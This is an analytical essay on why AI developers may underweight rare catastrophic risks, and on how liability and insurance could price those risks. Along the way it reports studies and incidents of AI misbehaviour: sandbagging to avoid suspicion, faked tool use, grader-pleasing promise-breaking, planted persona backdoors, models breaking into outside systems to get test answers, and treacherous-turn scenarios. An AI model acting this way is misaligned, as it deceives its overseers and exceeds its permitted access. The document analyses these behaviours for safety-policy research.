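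Evidence about self-driving cars accumulates much faster, but the risk it has to rule out is also far smaller. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. By the same rule, a robotaxi fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. At the rate California's robotaxis were carrying passengers in September 2025, that would take about five years.

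The upper limit is a pessimistic figure, not a best estimate. To see how much a clean record should change a developer's estimate, suppose it thinks the risk per trial is equally likely to be 1 in 200 or 1 in 10,000. After 100 clean trials, it should lower the chance of the higher risk from 50% to 38%, which reduces its average estimate of the risk by about a quarter. If a safety measure's value is proportional to the risk, a measure worth $100 million before the trials would be worth about $77 million after 100 clean trials and about $14 million after 600.

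A clean record is much stronger evidence against large risks. If the developer had been choosing between estimates of 1 in 20 and 1 in 10,000, 100 clean trials would have left less than a 1% chance that the higher figure was right.

These results depend on what the developer believed at the start. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that starting assumptions meant to be neutral can give conflicting answers. Under two common ones, the average risk after 100 clean trials is about 1% and about 0.5%. The paper also warns that using the upper limit in later decisions as a precaution can backfire. A developer that assumed a 3% risk for every danger it had not yet seen might neglect a known danger with a risk of 2%.

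Guttentag and Herring concede that when disasters are very far apart in time, rational updating can lead to the same behaviour as forgetting. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a company that cuts its safety spending after many quiet years is myopic or has rationally lowered its estimate of the risk.

### When the next system is different

The calculations so far assume that every trial carries the same risk. Guttentag and Herring give the example of a plain that floods about once every 25 years. If the land and the climate stay the same, several centuries of records give a good estimate of the risk. But if the causes change between disasters, old records are of little use for estimating future risk.

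AI developers replace their models every few months. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this is a problem for software in general. Software fails because of design mistakes, and an earlier program's good record is little evidence that a radically new one is reliable. Even a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it fixes.

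Repairs also tend to leave the rarest faults in place, because faults that often cause failures are found first. When one military-style command and control system was tested, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A developer that promptly fixes every failure its users report may therefore end up with far fewer reported failures but almost the same risk of a rare disaster.

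Old evidence is still useful if the change is modest. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a self-driving car moves to an area where difficult situations are less common, and 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area provide about as much evidence as 120 from the new one. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021) supports deploying self-driving cars on a limited scale at first and expanding as the record grows, but this approach gives only moderate confidence about early operation.

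More successful tests may not justify more confidence in a system, even if the system stays the same. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) considers a cautious assessor who is not sure the tests are independent. As tests without failures accumulate, this assessor's confidence can rise at first and then fall towards zero. One interpretation is that a very long run of successes may mean the tests keep repeating the same easy conditions.

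OpenAI has published data on how well one language model's record predicts the next model's. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about the use of tools. They had each new model continue real conversations users had held with an earlier model, and counted the failures. For GPT-5.4, this method predicted failure rates no better overall than assuming they were unchanged since GPT-5.2, partly because many of them had barely moved.

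But an earlier release, GPT-5.1, had misbehaved in a new way. It used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. Records of previous models' faults would not have included this, although the researchers found that their method would have caught it before release.

That fault was mild and fairly common. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is about 10%. A hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily.

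Developers can sometimes estimate a rare risk without waiting for it to happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each question in a set was to get a model to give dangerous information, such as how to make a toxic chemical, even when the model usually refused. They used the riskiest of 900 questions to predict the risk of the worst question among 90,000, and 86% of these predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The method assumes that later questions resemble the tested ones, so it cannot predict the risk from a new kind of use.

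### Learning about risk from experience

How people learn about rare events also affects how they respond to them. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Israel choices between pairs of gambles for small amounts of real money. Half read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before making their real choice. The table shows four of the six choices.

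| Gamble | Alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for sure | 36% | 72% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The second row most resembles a decision about a disaster. Its gamble loses slightly more on average than the sure loss. Most people who read the odds avoided the gamble, while most who learned by sampling accepted it. Across the experiment, people who read the odds chose as if they gave rare events more weight than their probability justified, and people who sampled chose as if they gave them less.

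One reason is that people sampled very little. They typically pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven per button, and someone who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an event with a probability of 10%. All 12 participants who saw the large loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. People also relied more on what they had seen recently. The second half of their samples predicted 75% of their choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

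Fox and Hadar objected in 2006 that this might reflect bad luck in sampling, and that people may weigh the events they have seen sensibly. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the effect goes beyond sampling error. If the only problem is that people have not seen the rare event, telling them the odds should help. But in a related experiment, people who knew the odds tended at first to prefer a sure loss of 1 to a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, then switched to the gamble after fewer than five rounds of experience. The participants in the Mars rover experiment also believed the stated risk of a storm and drove anyway.

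### Many small failures and no large one

People complain every day about small AI failures such as invented facts, needless refusals and embarrassing answers, so developers remember these failures and can easily justify spending money to prevent them. Meanwhile, each year without a catastrophe makes one seem less likely.

Suppose a developer's systems cause 50 small failures a year that cost society $2 million each, and have a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost $100 billion (these figures are invented). The small failures cost $100 million a year, and the disaster costs an average of $500 million a year. But there is a 95% chance that the developer's records after ten years will show 500 small failures and no disaster. If the developer then based its safety budget on those records, it would spend nothing on preventing disasters, which account for five-sixths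 of the expected harm.

It is less clear that developers think this way. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe on this scale, so nobody has a memory of one that could fade. Developers' staff know the danger mainly from arguments and forecasts, and people who learn about a rare event from a description tend to give it too much weight. Some staff may therefore overestimate the risk, at least until years of uneventful work change their minds. Williams and colleagues' remark about failures too rare to appear in a simulation shows that at least some people at OpenAI do not treat a clean test as proof of safety.

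Direct evidence is missing because AI companies do not regularly publish their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. If they recorded an estimate before each major release, researchers could check whether the estimates fell during quiet periods.

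## Risks that give no warning before disaster

A developer can learn from a failure only if it happens, someone notices it, and enough people survive to respond. Customers, courts and regulators also need something to react to, so they put little pressure on a developer to reduce a risk whose first visible failure is the catastrophe itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal."

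A disaster can arrive without warning for several reasons. The dangerous failure may have no smaller version, as with an AI system that behaves well until it is strong enough to take control. Smaller versions may also happen without anyone noticing, as the break-ins by Anthropic's models did for months. Or a developer may fix the small failures in a way that leaves their cause in place and makes it harder to see. Better detection can help with failures that people have overlooked, but not with those that have no smaller version.

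### How a penalty can draw effort away from hidden risks

A developer that knows about a hidden risk may still neglect it if outsiders punish only visible failures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this kind of problem with the example of teachers. Teachers paid according to their students' test scores may spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. The school may do better with weaker rewards for test scores, or none.

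The same reasoning applies to a developer with two safety tasks (the figures are invented). Let v be its effort on failures that users can see, such as insulting answers, and h its effort on failures that nobody has seen, such as a model that would deceive its developer if it could get away with it. Each unit of v saves the developer a penalty P. Outsiders don't reward h, but the developer's staff worry enough about hidden risks to make each unit of h worth 60 to it.

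Both tasks need the same researchers and computers, so more of one makes the other more expensive. Suppose one more unit of visible work costs v + h/2, and one more unit of hidden work costs h + v/2. The developer expands each task until another unit costs as much as it brings in:

v + h/2 = P

h + v/2 = 60.

With a penalty of 60, the developer puts 40 units of effort into preventing visible failures and 40 into preventing hidden ones. If the penalty doubles to 120, it puts 120 units into preventing visible failures and stops working on hidden ones. It looks more careful because its total safety effort has risen by half, even though it now neglects the hidden risk.

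This assumes that visible work does not reduce the risk of hidden failures. If it does, protection against them is h + kv, where the overlap k is how much a unit of visible work reduces that risk, as a fraction of how much a unit of hidden work does.

| Penalty | Visible work | Hidden work | Protection against hidden failures, no overlap | 25% overlap | 50% overlap | 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
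| 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| 90 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |

Up to a penalty of 120, raising the penalty reduces protection unless the overlap is at least 50%, because each extra unit of visible work displaces half a unit of hidden work. In general, a larger penalty helps only if the overlap exceeds the share of the extra visible work that comes at the expense of hidden work. Above 120, no hidden work is left to displace, so raising the penalty helps even with a small overlap, but slowly. With an overlap of 25%, the penalty would have to reach 200 to restore the protection that the developer provided at 60.

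This changes how large the penalty should be. Suppose a unit of protection is worth 90 to the public if it is against visible failures and 100 if it is against hidden ones. Shavell's rule for accidents would set the penalty at 90, the full harm. If courts can measure visible failures accurately, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, adapted to include the overlap, gives

P = 90 + (k − 0.5) × 100.

The best penalty is only 40 when there is no overlap. It is 90 at an overlap of 50% and 115 at 75%.

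It is hard to say how much the measures that prevent small accidents also help prevent disasters that come without warning. Training a chatbot to be polite probably does almost nothing to prevent deception. Software that alerts staff when an AI agent leaves its test environment would help against a careless agent, and against a scheming one that didn't know how to avoid the alarm.

The displacement may also be smaller than in the example. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic moved engineers from its product teams to security and reliability work. A developer can limit displacement by giving hidden risks their own staff and budget. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

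### When a fix hides the cause

Trying to reduce visible failures can increase hidden risk. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They make the software fail silently. Customers still have the same problems, but nobody fixes them because the executive no longer sees them.

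Wentworth thinks a common way of training AI hides problems from developers. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the answers they like more common. This removes some faults, but it also rewards the model for any mistake the raters overlook. A developer could train away every problem it sees and be left with the ones it can't see. Companies have always hidden problems from themselves, but Wentworth argues that humanity survived this because people in the 20th century would have found it hard to wipe out the species even if they had tried.

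In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found faults that remained in a model but no longer showed up in standard tests. Earlier research had shown that a model trained to write insecure computer code may also misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis. One proposed remedy is to mix the bad examples with good ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. The model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when they asked for the answers in a format that resembled computer code.

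A better remedy was to follow the training on insecure code with training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. This cut the model's rate of misaligned answers almost to zero on standard questions and to 0.41% in the code format.

A third remedy backfired in one experiment. The researchers used training examples that lead a model to call itself Hitler when a user asks for answers in a particular format. During training they added an instruction to adopt an unexpected character, so that the model would connect the odd behaviour with the instruction. In nine of ten attempts, this cut the rate of the behaviour from 31% to almost zero when the instruction was absent. But when the instruction was present, the models called themselves Hitler nearly every time, and many also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

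These were small experiments with faults that the researchers had planted, and Dubiński and colleagues still consider the remedies useful. But the researchers knew what might trigger the faults, and a developer would not know this about a fault it hadn't discovered. If customers and regulators judged the developer only by the standard questions, it would have no reason to keep looking for hidden faults.

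Some dangers go unnoticed even when training has not hidden them. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. Laboratory tests of the engines could not reveal the harm that lead would do to people over decades. Wentworth also imagines someone asking an AI to design a cheap home fusion generator. The generator works perfectly, and the owner publishes the plans without asking whether anyone could turn it into a bomb. No amount of testing it as a generator would have prompted the owner to ask.

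### When a good record builds false trust

Small accidents can also teach people the wrong lesson, even when everyone responds sensibly. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical future in which driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians. Accidents become rarer as engineers make the systems smarter, and people conclude from years of data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers later build a far more capable system and release it because it behaves well in every test, but it then turns against them.

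In what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts on its own goals once it is strong enough. It doesn't have to plan this from the beginning. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do so only by being helpful, and it becomes more helpful as it becomes more capable. Eventually it realizes it could achieve its goal more reliably by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. If it isn't yet strong enough to get away with this, it may hide the idea and keep being helpful.

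In Bostrom's story, feedback from accidents makes trucks and drones safer. The mistake is to expect the same trend to hold for a system that can understand what its developers want to see.

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, explains why tests may not expose such a system. Crash tests give a fairly good idea of how a car will perform in a real crash, and the worst result of a fault is usually a few accidents and a recall. But suppose an AI developer notices that its models sometimes deceive people, changes their training and then finds fewer cases. The models may have become more honest, or they may have become better at deception or at judging when someone would catch them. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while he was doping.

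A model could also be sincerely cooperative while people are in charge and change once it has a chance to take over. Karnofsky points out that nobody can safely test for this. Volkswagen's cars turned on their full emissions controls only during laboratory tests and polluted up to 40 times as much on the road. Karnofsky guesses that regulators discovered this by testing the cars on real roads and working out what the software did. An AI developer can't give a model a real opportunity to seize power, and it understands much less about how the model works than people understand about car software.

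Suppose a developer thinks that a new model is 90% likely to be safe, 5% likely to be dangerous in a way the tests would reveal, and 5% likely to be dangerous but able to pass them all. If the model passes, the chance that it is safe rises to about 95%. More tests of the same kind won't raise it further, so the developer needs a different kind of evidence.

### Smoke without a fire alarm

People may also fail to act on a warning they have seen. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky describes a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted or reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. In later versions, 75% of students responded when they were alone, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

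Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look foolish by panicking, so each tries to appear calm while watching the others do the same. A fire alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. Yudkowsky expects signs of approaching human-level AI to be like smoke, "always going to be arguable".

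The essay is about when AI will reach human-level intelligence, not about accidents. Events since then partly support it. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, AI has passed milestones such as winning at Go and creating art, but most people did not take them as a sign that human-level AI was close.

An accident may be harder to dismiss than an impressive performance by an AI, but a developer that pauses after one still risks looking foolish and losing its lead. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to search its own records, so a public admission can work a little like an alarm. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people leave a building when an alarm sounds partly because they have practised since childhood. Developers could likewise agree on how they would respond to a particular kind of failure before anyone has a reason to argue about what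 it means.

### Will weaker systems fail first?

Bostrom's story is less worrying if AI improves gradually. The first models inclined to deceive their developers would then probably be bad at it, and the developers would catch some of them. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay doubted that AI would suddenly overtake people at everything, because so far it had overtaken them only at narrow tasks and after a lot of work. Others disagreed.

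In a test, Claude Mythos Preview obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The deception was clumsy, since the model's written reasoning revealed it. A model that hid its reasons better might have gone unnoticed, but Anthropic now knows that its models can deceive in this way.

But danger can grow suddenly even if each ability improves gradually. Another reader imagined an AI that needs three abilities to match people overall and gains them one at a time. By the time it reaches human level in the last one, it may be far beyond human level in the other two. If a takeover required planning, hacking and concealment, for example, models that were excellent at planning and hacking might seem manageable until they also became good at concealment.

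*Truth and Advantage*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's response to a draft of Karnofsky's essay, accepts that researchers will be able to create small examples of the problem in a laboratory. But it argues that the problem is tied to the abilities that make AI useful. An AI that is good enough at reasoning will work out from indirect clues that the Earth is round, even if its developers would prefer it not to know. In the same way, it may work out that deceiving them would help it. On this view, people could have plenty of warning and still not know how to make a capable system safe.

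The good behaviour of today's AI models does not settle the disagreement. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". We would expect this if developers were gradually solving the problem, but people in Bostrom's story also see good behaviour before the treacherous turn.

### Models that learn to please their grader

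Researchers have begun to test whether models behave well for the wrong reasons. During reinforcement learning, a grader, often a computer program, scores the model's work. The model may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, instead of what its developer wants. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, this model behaves identically to one that learned the intended behavior.

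Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete a programming task.

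| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 percentage points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 percentage points |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it thought the grader rewarded honesty, but much less honest when it thought the grader did not. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

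The researchers also tested trivial preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the later versions followed the grader more strongly when it disagreed with users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. The models' preferences among those three changed much less, so the training seems to have increased the grader's influence specifically.

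These results support the worry that a fix can hide a problem. If a developer catches such a model lying and trains it to stop, the model may learn only that graders check for lies in that situation. Højmark and colleagues consider this likely but did not test it. Such a model would probably score well on safety tests, and customers would see nothing wrong until they used it where there was no grader or a poor one.

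But the results also show that developers can get a warning without an accident. The researchers measured the tendency as it grew during training, and they suggest that a sudden rise could alert a developer that its grader is rewarding something it shouldn't. Developers can also look for signs inside the model. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, even though neither its instructions nor its written reasoning mentioned one.

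The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and it does not show how the released o3, which had safety training, would behave. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make the method work, so if it found nothing in a new model, the method might have failed. More capable models might recognize that the beliefs were invented and hide their real preferences. When the researchers stated the grader's preference openly in earlier tests, some models identified it as a trap and sided with the users or the developer.

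No customer had complained about these versions of o3, because OpenAI had not released them. A developer that runs such tests pays for them and may publish embarrassing results, while a rival that tests less saves money. In the two-task example, such testing is hidden work, which the developer does only because its staff care about it.

### Were the 2026 break-ins a warning?

The 2026 incidents in which models broke into outside organizations seem to be a precursor of one kind of disaster, where a capable AI agent pursues its task recklessly and does enormous damage. The failures were small enough to survive, and the monitoring and isolation that developers added afterwards should also help against a more powerful agent. In terms of the two-task example, the overlap is probably high.

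OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test. This resembles the behaviour Højmark and colleagues measured, since the models pursued a good score in a way their developer would not have wanted. But the cause may be different, because a model could also cheat out of a narrow habit, without any general tendency to please graders.

The break-ins are much weaker evidence about a treacherous turn. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and it had told the models that their surroundings were simulated. A model waiting for a chance to take control would avoid such conspicuous failures. Developers will therefore tend to catch reckless models first, and correcting those may do nothing about models that are waiting for such a chance.

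The break-ins also expose a weakness in testing that Karnofsky did not emphasize. A model may behave worse when it thinks it is in a test, because it assumes its actions there don't matter. That may be why Anthropic's newer models still acted harmfully when the company recreated the incidents. But they might someday mistake a real network for a simulation, as the earlier models did.

### Which disasters have smaller versions?

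The catastrophic risks that people discuss differ a great deal in how much warning they are likely to give.

| Risk | Plausible smaller versions | What they may not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Large cyberattacks by people using AI | Many smaller attacks | How far a major attack would spread |
| Reckless AI agents | The 2026 break-ins | How agents with more power and access would behave |
| Biological weapons made with AI's help | Blocked or failed attempts | Whether the next attempt would succeed |
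| Slow damage to how people think or make decisions | Common, but hard to notice or trace to AI | The total effect after many years |
| An AI that waits until nobody can stop it | Clumsy deception by weaker models, and laboratory tests | Whether a capable model is honest or hiding its intentions |

Misuse by people leaves the clearest evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. Cyberattacks range from small to large, so victims, insurers and governments can learn from the small ones and press developers to respond.

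With biological weapons, there may be few smaller disasters between a failed attempt and an epidemic. The warnings are mostly suspicious requests to an AI model, which the developer sees but its customers and the courts usually do not. A developer that studies these requests can improve its safeguards before anyone is hurt, but it faces little outside pressure to do so.

Slow damage from AI would resemble the damage from leaded petrol. Wentworth quotes Paul Christiano's warning that AI will be better at goals that are easy to measure than at the ones people care about. It might reduce reported crime without preventing crime, or persuade voters without helping them decide what is true. Small versions of this could be happening all the time. But if every measure people rely on keeps improving, they may never agree that anything has gone wrong, and no single developer would get the blame.

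An AI that hides harmful aims until it can act on them successfully is the closest to a pure no-warning risk. Developers may catch early models that try to deceive them and fail. If such cases later become rare, the developers may have solved the problem, or the models may have become good enough at deception to avoid detection. Customers, investors and courts would see the same clean record either way.

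## Making developers pay for risk before a catastrophe

A developer cannot pay damages for a disaster that bankrupts it or destroys the courts. Lawyers and economists have therefore looked for ways to charge developers before a disaster happens. Some of these charges depend on smaller accidents, but others, such as insurance premiums and penalties for failing a safety test, do not.

### Harm that a developer cannot pay for

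*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how firms behave when an accident could cost more than they own. As an invented example, suppose a developer owns $10 billion, and its systems have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to lose only 0.1% of $10 billion, or $10 million. A safety measure that halves the risk is therefore worth $500 million a year to society but only $5 million a year to the developer.

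Whether a developer adopts the measure also depends on the legal rule. If the measure costs $8 million a year, a developer under strict liability will skip it. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so if courts consider the measure reasonable care, the developer will adopt it to avoid the whole $10 million. But to prove negligence, victims of an AI system would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of work by the law professor Gabriel Weil, predicts that this will be extremely difficult and says that not building the system does not count as such a precaution.

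The largest companies can pay for a lot of damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimated in 2025 that a sudden liability of $20 billion could bankrupt many AI start-ups but not Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion and has since reached a market value of more than $1 trillion. But a $1 trillion disaster would probably wipe out much of a developer's market value before victims could collect anything.

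Shavell also considered criminal penalties, because the fear of prison can deter people who have little money to lose. In the autumn of 2026, US senators from both parties proposed civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

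### Charging for a catastrophe in smaller cases

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes raising the damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. The developer would then pay for the risk it took while it could still afford to.

In the example, a 0.1% yearly chance of $1 trillion in harm amounts to $1 billion in expected harm a year. If the developer's systems also cause ten smaller accidents a year that reveal the same danger, courts would add $100 million to the damages for each. The developer would then expect to pay the full $1 billion a year, and halving the risk would save it $500 million a year, as much as society gains.

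Weil imagines an AI system that recruits people for a drug trial by deceiving or coercing them, and conceals this from its operators. The drug harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000. If using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm was $2 billion. Dividing that among the participants would give each of them another $20 million.

Some accidents reveal more about the larger danger than others. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* therefore sets the extra award in each case at

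S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. C_P is the victim's own loss, and C_T is the total loss in all the smaller cases. E_P measures how much precautions against this kind of accident also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the accidents also halve the risk, and lower if they reduce the risk by less. E_A is the average of E_P over all the cases.

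Suppose the ten accidents each cause $10 million in losses. In five of them, an AI agent deceived its users, and E_P is 1 for each. The other five came from bad advice, and E_P is 0.2 for each. The average E_P is 0.6, so the extra award is about $167 million in each deception case and $33 million in each bad-advice case. The total is still $1 billion.

Under this formula, a developer gains little by preventing only the visible accidents. If it cuts them from ten to five without reducing the catastrophic risk, the extra damages in each remaining case double. But if it prevents every accident, it pays nothing, however large the catastrophic risk.

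### Problems with the proposal

Courts would need an estimate of N. If experts disagree over whether the yearly risk is 0.01% or 1%, the extra damages in the example could range from $100 million to $10 billion a year. Weil suggests using tests of the model to estimate the chance that it is capable of causing a particular catastrophe and, if it is, the chance that it would do so. Juries would have to set aside what the accident revealed and ask what a reasonable developer could have known when it released the system. Weil replies to sceptics that any policy to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of how large the risk is, and that an accident at least helps experts choose which dangers to examine.

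American law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they limit the amount. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In Weil's drug trial, the extra award is 200 times the compensation.

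The court has sometimes allowed more. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, partly because the company's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that states may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the case. Colby (2008), in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes this ruling as revolutionary. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be people outside the lawsuit. Legislators could drop the requirement of malice but could not override a constitutional limit.

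Larger awards would also give developers more reason to hide accidents. If a hidden accident has a 40% chance of coming to light and damages are $10 million, hiding it saves the developer $6 million on average. With another $100 million in damages, it would save $66 million. But victims would receive the extra money, so those who knew the cause would have a strong reason to sue and would not settle cheaply. A developer could still hide the cause by describing deception by its model as an ordinary software fault.

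The proposal works worst when smaller accidents are rare. If a revealing accident happened only once in 100 years on average, the extra damages would have to be $100 billion. A developer with $10 billion could not pay them, so its expected payment would fall from $1 billion a year to $100 million. An AI that waits until nobody can stop it may cause no smaller accident first. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepted that the framework would not deter such risks well, and that it might lead companies to eliminate the warnings without doing much about the danger. For the second reason, Weil wants the formula to give heavy weight to E_P.

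### How insurance could charge for risk in advance

Weil would require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models became more dangerous, so they would pay premiums for losses that might never happen. A developer could release a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it at an affordable price, or investors to put up enough money instead. The insurer might also be more cautious than a developer that did not believe the model was dangerous.

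Shavell's analysis shows that compulsory insurance works only if insurers can see how careful their clients are. In one of his examples, an electricity company owns $200 million and has a nuclear plant where an accident could cause $1 billion in harm. Suppose that extra inspections cost $1 million a year and make an accident one percentage point less likely. Without insurance, the company can lose only the $200 million it owns, so the inspections save it $2 million a year on average and it carries them out. If the law requires $1 billion of cover and the insurer can check the inspections, carrying them out cuts the premium by $10 million. If the insurer can't check them, the premium stays the same and the insurer would pay for any accident, so the company has no financial reason to inspect and compulsory insurance makes an accident more likely.

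An insurer of AI developers would need to see safety tests, monitoring records and reports of near misses, and understand how much each precaution reduced the risk. Developers have most of this information and expertise. Insurers also have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, and competition may push their prices too low, as it did for banks before 1982. If five insurers estimate the yearly risk at between 0.05% and 0.15%, developers will tend to buy from the one with the lowest estimate.

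*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends requiring developers to buy catastrophe cover from a single specialized insurer, preferably a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its clients. Without competitors, it would not have to underprice risk to win business. The paper's author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI insurance company and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, also supports a mutual, which would enforce standards and have developers review one another's incidents. These reviews would resemble the nuclear industry's inspections, but with the developers' own money at stake. However, a mutual run by developers might share their optimism about risk.

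Insurance cover is also limited. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of it, and that all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion to absorb losses. At a risk of 0.1%, a fair premium for $20 billion of cover is $20 million a year, only 2% of the expected harm in the example. An insurer would charge nothing for a catastrophe after which nobody could make a claim. Trout hopes that precautions against insurable disasters would also make uninsurable ones less likely.

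### How insurers responded in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, brokers generally expected developers' existing policies to cover small AI failures, such as invented facts. Those policies almost certainly excluded warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, so the economy was largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, was also preparing exclusions for generative AI.

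More insurers moved to exclude AI in 2026. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November, exclusions were spreading through policies for general liability and professional mistakes. But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* found that some British insurers had begun to cover AI explicitly, while American ones concentrated on exclusions.

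Much of this reporting concerns businesses that use AI, not the companies that develop it. An insurance exclusion makes a business bear its own losses, so the business may demand safer products from its supplier. But a blanket exclusion applies equally to the products of careful and careless developers, so it does not reward safety the way a lower premium would. Allen (2026) worries in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that exclusions will mainly discourage businesses from using AI.

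### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Private insurers could not cover the worst accidents, and companies hesitated to build reactors without that coverage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy the private insurance that was available, and the government promised to pay up to $500 million more.

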